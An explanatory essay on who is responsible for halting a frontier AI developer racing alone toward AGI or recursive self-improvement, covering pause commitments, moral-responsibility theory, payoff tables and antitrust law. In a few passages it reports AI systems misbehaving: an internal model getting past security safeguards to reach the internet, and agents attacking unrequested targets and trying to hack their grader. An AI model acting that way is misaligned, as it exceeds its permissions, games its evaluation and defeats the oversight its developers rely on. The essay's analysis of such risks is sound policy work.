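# Who must halt an AGI-level system when only one party is racing to build it

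## What a one-sided race is and what there is to halt

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of their own leaders warn that it could be dangerous. The usual defence of building it anyway, and building it fast, is that somebody else will if they do not. In a one-sided race, one party pursues a given level of capability at full speed while the others do not, cannot or have stopped, so it has no rival close enough to matter. The defence is then much weaker, and it becomes pressing to know who is responsible for stopping that party.

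A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability that exists, such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, or OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a government has said it will change course. AGI is a poor threshold because "most intellectual work" has no clear boundary, and a company could cross it months before anyone agreed that it had. By late 2026, most of the argument has moved to the point at which AI systems do the work of building more capable AI systems. This threshold is narrower and may well arrive before AGI in the full sense.

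### Recursive self-improvement, partial and full

This is called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a sufficiently capable machine could help design a more capable one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes a research arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, in which the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. No program has to rewrite its own code, although the word "self" misleads people into thinking so. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise uses "self" only to mean that the process feeds back into itself.

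People also use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for very different things. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, lists models that revise their own answers, models that train on data they generated, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement* (2026), some companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others count only fully autonomous work. RSI began years ago under the loose definition, but Anthropic, for instance, had not reached it under the strict one by September 2026. A company that promises to stop "at RSI" therefore commits to very little until it says which definition it means.

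In partial RSI, AI writes the code and runs the experiments while people choose the problems and judge the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, places the company roughly at this stage. Its staff give Claude a goal and no longer need to specify a method, but Claude is still much weaker at choosing goals. Fortune reported that by September Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision. In full RSI, each model designs and trains its successor without human involvement.

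The limits on pace also differ. While people still review the work, they are the slow part, and Anthropic reports that human code review is already a bottleneck. Without people in the process, progress depends on the supply of computing power and how efficiently the systems learn to use it. Anyone hoping to halt full RSI from outside would probably have to start with the chips.

The danger probably begins before humans have left AI research entirely. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole research operation, staff included, using three quantities: gain (how much a more capable AI model could raise later research productivity), closure (roughly, how much of that potential survives testing, training and deployment), and the delay before an improvement leads to faster research. Closure can be high even with many people involved, provided they evaluate and integrate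 the AI's contributions efficiently. A company could therefore truthfully report that humans remain in the loop while capability compounds almost as fast as it would without them. The paper's model also suggests two ways to slow this process. Barring staff from using the best AI model for research lowers closure, because its potential to speed up the work goes unused, and requiring outside testing before each new training run lengthens the delay.

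### Three ways to race alone

One company may be ahead of rivals that are still trying to catch up. Whether the race is one-sided then depends on the lead, meaning the time the runner-up would need to reach the leader's present capability. With a two-year lead, "they will build it if we do not" is true only of a fairly distant date, and the leader could pause for some of the time before then. A two-week lead is too short for the race to be one-sided in any useful sense.

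One country may race to build AGI while others pursue different goals, such as spreading existing AI through their factories and public services. People dispute whether this describes the United States and China. Where it does, the usual defence of racing, that a rival would otherwise get there first, holds for only some parties. Three closely matched companies in the racing country could each point to a real rival, but their government, which could restrain all three at once, could not.

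A race can also be one-sided because everyone else has stopped and one party has not. Anthropic worries mainly that such a hold-out would cheat, since "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead." Others expect open refusal. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who gave a slowdown "zero chance" and named Elon Musk as someone who would never join one. Musk did back a call to slow down three months later, so Giansiracusa may be wrong about him, though endorsing a slowdown is far easier than carrying one out. A hold-out has the weakest claim of anyone to the usual defence that others would build the system anyway, because the others have stopped and nobody would be building it if the hold-out stopped too. Its refusal does, however, let everyone who stopped use that defence again.

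### What there is to halt

"Stop" could mean at least four things, and different people hold the switch for each.

- A training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model. The developer's engineers can end one with a command, and because they save copies along the way they can usually resume it. Whoever owns the data centre, often a cloud company, can also cut off the machines. A government would normally have to order one of these two to act, and it would first have to know that the run exists. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.
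- A release. The developer decides whether customers get the model, and a government may be able to overrule it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts. But blocking a release leaves the model on the company's own servers, where staff can go on using it.
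- The use of a model to build its successor. This is the halt that RSI calls for, and outsiders can do least about it, because the work goes on inside the company, task by task. In practice it is a rule about what employees may ask the model to do. Willison (2026) carries one version on a software weblog: the lab with the top-ranked model agrees not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else may. The proposal's argument is that the frontier then cannot advance, by definition. That is too quick. A second lab could use the borrowed model to overtake the first, and the frontier would have moved. Among evenly matched labs the rule would produce a relay. Where the others are far behind or not trying, it would come much closer to a real halt.
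- A system already running. The operator can shut down the copies on its servers, at some cost to the customers who rely on them. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or somebody has stolen them, no one can reach every copy. All of this also assumes that the system does not resist. One of the futures Anthropic describes is that today's rare misalignments compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them, and in that world there may be no working switch at all.

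A promise only to "pause" doesn't specify which work will stop. A company could suspend its large training runs and still use its best model to design the next one.

### Who is responsible, in three senses

The question of who is responsible for a dangerous system can mean who caused the danger, who is legally answerable for it, or who has the duty and the power to stop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* similarly separates causing an outcome from being properly accountable for it, and separates both from "responsibility" in the sense of an obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* distinguishes judging people for what they did from asking what they must now do, and legal judgment from moral judgment.

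The three answers can be different parties. Suppose a developer trains a model, a criminal group steals it, and the stolen copies run in another company's data centre. The developer helped to cause the danger. A court would hold the thieves responsible, and perhaps the developer too, for carelessness. Only the data-centre company can shut the copies down immediately. When there is a single racer, it will often be the answer to all three questions. But a company can create a danger lawfully, and there may then be no legal remedy until somebody is hurt. The racer may also be the party least willing to use its power to halt the system.

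David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, has an influential theory of what he calls remedial responsibility, the duty to put a bad situation right. The theory explains how this duty falls on one party in particular, which may not have caused the situation. Miller first developed it in *Distributing responsibilities* (2001) and gave a fuller list of criteria for assigning the duty in a 2007 book, *National Responsibility and Global Justice*. Each criterion is a way a possible helper can be connected to the person in trouble.

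Collins, in *Distributing States’ Duties*, adapts an example of Miller's that shows how they work. A climber in a team injures himself and needs help down the mountain. Who should go with him? With a little filling in, the case covers the whole list:

- causal link: the teammate who knocked the rock loose;
- fault: the same teammate, if she did it through carelessness;
- benefit: whoever now gets his place in the summit party;
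- capacity: the strongest climber;
- community ties: his sister, or his closest friend on the team.

(The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* (2015) counts six, because it lists responsibility for an outcome separately from bare causation.)

Which connection counts most depends on the case. Strength matters if the injury is serious, since someone may have to carry him, but a friend may be the better companion if it is slight. The connections also add up, so a strong sister who caused the fall is an easy choice. Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, quotes Miller's concession that "there is no algorithm" for weighing the criteria and that people have to rely on their intuitions. This is a weakness in a test, because two people can agree on every fact about the accident and still send different climbers.

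Miller noticed that capacity mixes effectiveness with burden, since the strongest swimmer on a beach may also be the one whom a rescue would distress most. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), a short blog essay, replies that distress or ruined clothes don't reduce the swimmer's capacity unless they actually impair the rescue. The burden may matter, but as a separate consideration. That seems right. A leading developer can stop its own training run more surely than anyone else can, whatever it would lose by doing so. Collins also suggests that burden weighs less against some connections to a problem than others, so someone at fault may have to bear more than someone who merely happens to be able to help. If so, a developer that recklessly created a danger has less room to object to the burden of halting it than a distant government does.

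Miller (2007), in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, discusses cases where nothing singles out one person to help. The more people are present when a man collapses in the street, the less likely any of them is to help, perhaps mainly because no one in particular would be to blame for his death. An authority, such as a policeman, can solve this by assigning tasks, or people can share a norm that picks out one of them. If neither happens, Miller allows for a "protection gap", in which the victims can rightly demand help and every possible helper can rightly refuse because the burden is too great. A one-sided race still has many bystanders (rival companies, the home government, other countries), and each can wait for the others to act.

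Miller was writing about nations and about people already in need. Brooks argues for extending the theory to bodies such as churches and professions, and extending it to companies is a similar step. Applying it to prevention instead of remedy is harder, because fault and benefit are difficult to assign before anything has gone wrong. Capacity is easier to judge in advance, which is one reason to expect it to matter a lot in assigning responsibility.

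There are five main answers to the question of who must halt a lone racer. The first is unilateral restraint, which means the leading developer must stop without waiting for anyone else. The second is conditional commitment, which means developers should stop only together, each committing to stop if the others verifiably do. The third is that nobody should stop the leader, because everyone is safer if it keeps going. The fourth would give the developer's own government the power to halt it, and the fifth would let other countries step in if that government will not.

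## The view that the developer in front must stop on its own

The simplest answer is that whoever is building a dangerous system should stop, whatever others do. The developer creates the risk by training the system, and it can end the work sooner than anyone else. If it is racing alone, it also cannot justify continuing by saying that a rival would build the system anyway, and stopping would end the race.

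A lone developer also loses less by stopping. It keeps its saved models, its computers and most of its staff, and it can resume in the lead if nobody has caught up in the meantime. A company with close rivals could not count on still being ahead.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Philosophers were arguing about this excuse long before anyone applied it to AI. Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in 1973. George, a chemist with a family to support, can get a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He hates the idea, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. Jonathan Glover examined the general form of the reasoning two years later in a paper called *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

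1. If I refuse, somebody else will do it.
2. They will do it about as soon, and the results will be at least as bad.
3. So the outcome will be no better if I refuse.
4. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.
5. So it is not wrong for me to do it.

Most of the philosophical replies reject step 4. Williams thought that George's own commitments count, and that morality cannot treat him as merely a means of producing outcomes. Glover discussed a similar line from Solzhenitsyn: let the lie come into the world, but not through me. But Glover judged acts by their consequences, and he suspected that this attitude had too much to do with keeping one's own hands clean. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), rejected step 4 without appealing to clean hands. In his example, two gunmen shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman made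 a difference, yet it would be absurd to acquit both. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Two AI companies that are level in the race are in much the same position when each uses the other as its excuse.

Glover was arguing against a related mistake, the idea that a contribution too small to notice counts for nothing. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit stole one bowl, each would plainly have harmed somebody. Instead, each takes one bean from every bowl. No victim could notice the loss of a single bean, but the whole village goes hungry. A developer that calls its own effect on the pace of AI negligible makes the same mistake.

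The dispute over step 4 is unsettled, but it doesn't need settling in a one-sided race, because the argument fails earlier. Step 1 requires a replacement who is willing and able to do the work and close to doing it. In George's case, that was the next man on the list. Step 3 is nearly true if an equally careless rival is two weeks behind, but false if the rival is two years behind, because in that time researchers might learn how to make the system safe or a government might act. Any force the excuse still has depends on the claim that the follower would be no more careful.

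A defender of the leader can reply that if it stops, others will take its place. Some of its researchers will leave, investors will look elsewhere, and a company that had been content with third place may see an opening. A race that is one-sided today might therefore not stay so after a halt. But for as long as the leader continues, it also helps rivals catch up, because they copy its methods, train on its models' answers and use its results to raise money. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

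### Who makes the demand

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse the company of warning that recursively self-improving AI could escape human control while itself racing "to build it first", and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported that about 430 people had signed by the following evening. The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and, as *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) noted, Guillaume Verdon, who became a leading champion of building AI faster under the name "Beff Jezos". The text asks readers to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" but does not demand a halt, and Verdon's support suggests that a signature is weak evidence that the signer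 wants one.

Two of the signers asked for more. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has campaigned against uncontrolled AI development for years. The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) presents their arguments. Tegmark accuses Anthropic of double-dealing. He says its executives publicly warn of systems that could cause human extinction, while privately boasting to prospective investors that RSI is their "competitive advantage". The institute supports this with Anthropic's stock-market filing, in which the company disclosed that Claude writes over 90% of its own code. It also cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, that AI has nearly doubled the speed of Anthropic's development. If Tegmark is right, Anthropic can't plead ignorance, which matters for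 judging fault but doesn't by itself show that stopping alone would help.

Aguirre thinks that a company serious about keeping people safe and in charge should "immediately stop the drive for RSI", without waiting for legislation, and then push for binding laws that make its competitors do the same.

Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, made a wider appeal on the same day. In *Stop!*, Ralston (2026) addresses everyone who builds frontier AI and asks individual researchers to "just walk away". He argues that specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can deliver much of AI's life-saving benefit without general superintelligence. In response to fears about the economic cost, he says that businesses have barely begun to use existing models. He concedes that China is competing and "not far behind", but sees little use in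 finishing first "if the finish line sits on the edge of a cliff". The strength of that last reply depends on how likely one thinks disaster is. Someone who gives the leader a nine-in-ten chance of getting through safely will still care a good deal about who finishes first.

These people think a developer should stop even with competitors close behind. None of them claims that the race is one-sided. The signers of the statement write of "Anthropic and its rivals", and Ralston names China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, "and do so unconditionally". This position is harder to defend than the view that a lone racer should stop, which requires only the premise that a developer should not create a grave danger that nobody else was about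 to create.

The blogger Scott Alexander named the position "SURA", for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in order to attack it. He says its supporters believe that safety-minded companies must stop "regardless of whether they expect race dynamics to continue in their absence" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*). Alexander would like everyone to stop together, but he thinks stopping alone amounts to surrender. He compares it to asking Ukraine to lay down its arms, or asking one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs (reproduced in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

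Each of those comparisons involves an enemy, so none of them shows that a developer without a rival would be surrendering by stopping. Pace's example in reply fits the one-sided case much better. Drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens starts arming too, planning to seize power first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. The government breaks up the cartels' plot. Pace asks whether it should now reward the citizens' militia or arrest it as well, and clearly expects the answer to be arrest. The militia's only justification was the threat from the cartels, which is now gone.

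### Anthropic's answer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the company's course in two essays. In the first, in September 2026, he wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". The second, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), explains why the company is building frontier models anyway. He argues that the odds of disaster are not fixed and depend on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He concludes that a careful company at the frontier can lower the risk for everyone if others follow its example.

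Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and stresses that he does not mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take much more interest in the practice. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

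He considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he adds.

This is a serious answer, but most of it depends on the leader having close competitors. Amodei introduces the argument with the words "in a world with a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". In a one-sided race, the leader would still speed up the field, but hardly anyone would be near enough to copy its good example. Even in a close race, the strategy may not require the lead. Amodei allows in a footnote that it still works to some extent from behind, and Mowshowitz (2026) builds on this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic is running two races at once and draws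 others into both, so if second place is enough to raise standards, running ahead is not worth it.

The belief that people can build AI safely is the reason that still applies to a lone racer. The promise to stop if that belief changes is weak. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. A person can hold that view and still think safe AI is possible, so an estimate that high would not require the company to stop. Amodei names no level of risk that would, and no one outside the company decides when it has changed its mind.

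### What companies promised before 2026

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its Charter of April 2018. The company worried that the last stretch before AGI could become a race without time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

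The clause in OpenAI's charter that is often cited as a promise to stop places no restraint on the developer in front. It has the runner-up stop competing and help the leader. This would deliberately make the race one-sided, in the hope that a leader without pursuers would take more care. The clause also left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was close enough and safe enough to deserve help, and the company's own board could drop it. Honoring the clause would have meant giving up the race, which gives a company a strong reason to find that the conditions do not hold. In late 2026 OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic, the rival founded on a promise of safety.

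Anthropic bound itself more directly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined a series of safety levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, and committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safeguards. The commitment applied whatever other developers did, except in extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. By October 2024, Anthropic had widened the exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This made the no-difference argument part of company policy, in a fairly scrupulous form, since the other developer had to have passed the threshold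 already or be about to pass it.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around competition. Many of the stricter safeguards became recommendations for the industry. The company still undertakes to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if it lacks a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it has a significant lead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop training while competitors went ahead. The company also argued that the least careful developers would set the pace if the careful ones paused, that no company could meet the strictest safeguards alone, and that tests for dangerous abilities had proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a threshold had been crossed.

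The Future of Life Institute describes the change as abandoning the promise to pause unsafe development. That is about right for a close race but goes too far for a one-sided race, because the duty to delay still applies to a developer with a long lead, though only in that case. However, Anthropic itself judges how long its lead is and whether it has contained the risk, and a company that wants to keep going will be inclined to find the lead short. The delay also cannot last longer than the lead, even if the danger does. The history of the policy shows how easily a company can withdraw such a promise. Anthropic's board could amend the text after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its mission, and the company changed the original promise when it became inconvenient.

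### What they did in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI was the first of the two to slow down that autumn. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around its security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. A stop is easiest to justify inside a company after an incident, because the engineers have a specific fault to fix. But with recursive self-improvement, waiting until a fault appears could be too late.

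On 30 November, Anthropic announced two steps that no incident had prompted. First, it had delayed pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by then, and that the delay freed staff who found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Second, for 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable.

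The postponement applies to only one training run. Researchers can still work on the next model and use existing models to help. The waiting period comes closer to addressing the real problem, since it restricts the use of a model to build its successor. But it covers only the newest model, so for those two weeks Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous one and lose only the newest model's advantage over it. Anthropic also decides which models count as advancing the frontier, and it calls the arrangement an experiment. It can lengthen the wait, as Amodei has said it may, or end it. Public shareholders could perhaps sue if the company misdescribed what it was doing, but probably not if it openly changed course.

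It is harder to determine how much the steps hurt the companies. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, and that Anthropic had raised $81 billion from new shareholders less than two weeks before the announcement. Those shareholders did not seem alarmed, as the stock was up about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's price proves little, but it is some evidence against the idea that investors would immediately punish any delay.

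The steps are small compared with what Amodei himself recommends. He wants legislators to impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days on every frontier company, and Anthropic adopted less than a quarter of that on its own. Lifland (2026) estimated the difference in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. The table gives the model's median estimates of how much each measure would delay two milestones, assuming the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress.

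| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week postponement of the training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland suspects this is slightly too low and stresses that the estimates for the waiting periods are very uncertain. He still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly as practice for a longer one.

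Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return, and that nothing else advances during the waits. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, so the policy gives humanity less than three more months. Lifland's estimates suggest that the delay may be even shorter, though his milestones would come earlier than Häggström's. Häggström's main objection is that a three-month delay seems generous only when compared with going at full speed, and Anthropic could also choose not to build the system.

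Others think a leading company should not hold back at all, or distrust its motives when it says it will. They wrote before the November announcement, but their objections apply to it. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, an essay sponsored by the automation company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that careful development is expensive and that only a company with a lead can undertake it. Decker also argues that if the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. This is a good argument against giving up a short lead, but it supports delay by a developer far in front, since Decker includes delay "whenever a risky situation comes up" among the precautions that a lead makes possible.

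Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reads Amodei's September essay as self-interested and says the word "frontier" "functions like a moat". Slowing the frontier would benefit a company that is already there. This suspicion is reasonable for rules that Anthropic wants the government to impose on everyone, but less so for a wait that Anthropic imposes only on itself, which gives its rivals two extra weeks. At most, the company would gain a reputation for restraint, though 14 days would be a small sacrifice for that.

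A company could do much more without shutting down. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who also signed the November statement, outlines how in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). A frontier company would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and possibly its smaller capability experiments. It would define the pause by its own teams and projects, which is far easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. It would move the affected staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. If others did not pause in response, it would resume training.

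Irving's plan greatly weakens the surrender objection, because the company risks only a limited part of its lead. But the plan lets the company resume if its rivals refuse to stop too, which assumes that other developers are racing. A company racing alone would need a different condition for resuming, such as evidence that the next model is safe.

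## The view that developers should stop only together

Irving would have one company stop first and see whether the others follow, whereas Anthropic prefers the reverse order. In its June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic wrote that if developers could check that others around the world had stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that everyone else at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This commitment is soft as well as conditional, because "we expect that we would" is weaker than "we will".

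Anthropic calls a lone pause "achievable immediately" but thinks it would accomplish much less than a joint one, because it would mainly change who is in front. It would not start the wider deliberation about AI that the company thinks is missing. At worst, the least cautious developers would catch up and everyone would be less safe.

Anthropic sets four conditions for a credible pause:

- Several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier take part, in more than one country.
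- They all stop under the same conditions.
- Each can verify that the others have stopped.
- They settle what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

Verification gets most of the attention. Anthropic thinks that even detecting a breach, which is easier than proving that everyone has complied, is much harder for AI than for other technologies. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as evidence that rivals can build a verification system, but concedes that such systems took decades and that "we don't have that long". The last condition could make a pause fail just as easily. Companies that had agreed to stop at RSI could argue for months about whether it had arrived, and a pause with no agreed way to end would look to investors like a ban.

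### Three steps and a letter

By September Dario Amodei had a plan that could begin before all four conditions were in place. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for the urgency. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, among them Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents had even tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the whole internet. The plan has three steps:

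1. Embedded evaluators. Outside assessors work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support to be legal.
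3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach terms with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone. That step makes a slowdown easier to check but does not slow anything down, and in September every part of the plan that would limit the pace still depended on others. Amodei also stressed that pacing does not mean halting. The aim is to gain time for safety research, which he thinks is much more useful now than in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause. Studying AI's dangers on the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers could learn a lot from them in an extra year or two.

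Employees of the leading companies had already taken a similar position in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the first-day count, and Willison later recorded 1,324 signers. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs a rival. In the central passage, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they say that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

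The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". That probably helped to collect signatures, since people who want a pause next month and people who hope never to need one could both sign. Pachocki was blunter in a September blog post, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

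### The payoffs with a rival and without one

The usual explanation for why people who believe this don't simply stop is that they face a prisoner's dilemma, as in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amanda Askell, a philosopher who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and colleagues had described the general problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes their definition of a collective action problem as one in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party believes that its own interest lies in defecting. Felstead adds that each lab may also think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it in particular should keep going.

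The numbers here are invented to illustrate the structure. Companies A and B are equally far along, and each can pause or race. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. A gains one point by racing either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. If A then stops alone, it drops to 1 and B rises to 4.

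A conditional commitment removes the two lopsided cells. If neither company has to pause unless both do, and each can see whether the other is complying, the only outcomes left are 3 each and 2 each, so the choice is easy. Felstead's example of what happens without such an arrangement is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that no lab could be confident the others would follow. That may be right, but the labs may also have seen no need to pause, and Amodei evidently saw none.

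Now suppose that only A would gain from racing. B is years behind, or is busy putting existing AI into factories, so it would lose a point by racing and gain nothing. B's choice no longer affects A.

| | B holds off | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 4, 0 |

B holds off whatever A does. A races, which gives A 4 and B 1. This is bad for B and for everyone else exposed to the danger, whose payoffs aren't in the table. But A gets its best possible result and would lose a point if both companies held off for 3 each, so this isn't a collective action problem. The two companies can't strike a bargain either, because B has no racing to give up in exchange. A no longer fears being overtaken, and its only remaining reason to race is the prize.

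The payoff of 4 for racing alone is right only if A would rather win a dangerous race than pause along with everyone else. Anthropic's promise implies the opposite, because a company with that preference would break its promise as soon as its rivals stopped. If racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner may lose control of what it has built, then A does better in the second table by pausing, even without a promise from anyone else.

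Replacing each 4 in the first table with the same 2 gives an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each company wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Good verification might then be enough, whereas with the original numbers the companies would also need some penalty for cheating. People who favour stopping together usually talk as though this were the game. If it is, they have already accepted that a developer with no rival should stop.

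### Coordinated pausing, step by step

Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett the most developed proposal for a joint pause. It has five steps:

1. Developers have their frontier models tested for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to contain it.
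5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds defined in advance.

Suppose one of the tests checks whether a model can design and train a successor without human help, and A's newest model can. A stops developing the model, and B and C learn of the result. They halt their own similar models, although none of those has failed a test. Researchers then work out, say, how to monitor a model that is doing AI research, and all three companies resume development when their monitoring meets the agreed standard.

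The scheme answers some of the questions that Anthropic's essay leaves open, since a failed test triggers the pause and a passed threshold lifts it. It also lets other kinds of work continue. But the scheme depends on the tests, and Anthropic has already complained that tests for dangerous abilities gave ambiguous results. A company that dreads a pause has a reason not to test very thoroughly, and its competitors have little reason to push for more thorough testing because they would have to pause too.

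Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of the scheme. In the least binding, each lab decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In another, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. The labs could also sign a formal agreement with one another. Labs are more likely to comply with the more binding versions, but these are also more likely to be illegal.

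### Why a joint pause may break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, whatever the justification. These include price-fixing and agreements to make, develop or sell less, known as output restrictions. A coordinated pause is, on its face, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

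Felstead sees little danger in the loosest version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, because labs that decide separately have not agreed to anything. The version with a shared auditor is riskier, since one firm's failed test still cuts another firm's output. A formal agreement could be illegal per se. A pause works because of its commitments, notices to other labs, verification and penalties for cheating, but a plaintiff could use each of these to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. Anthropic's four conditions would also be useful evidence.

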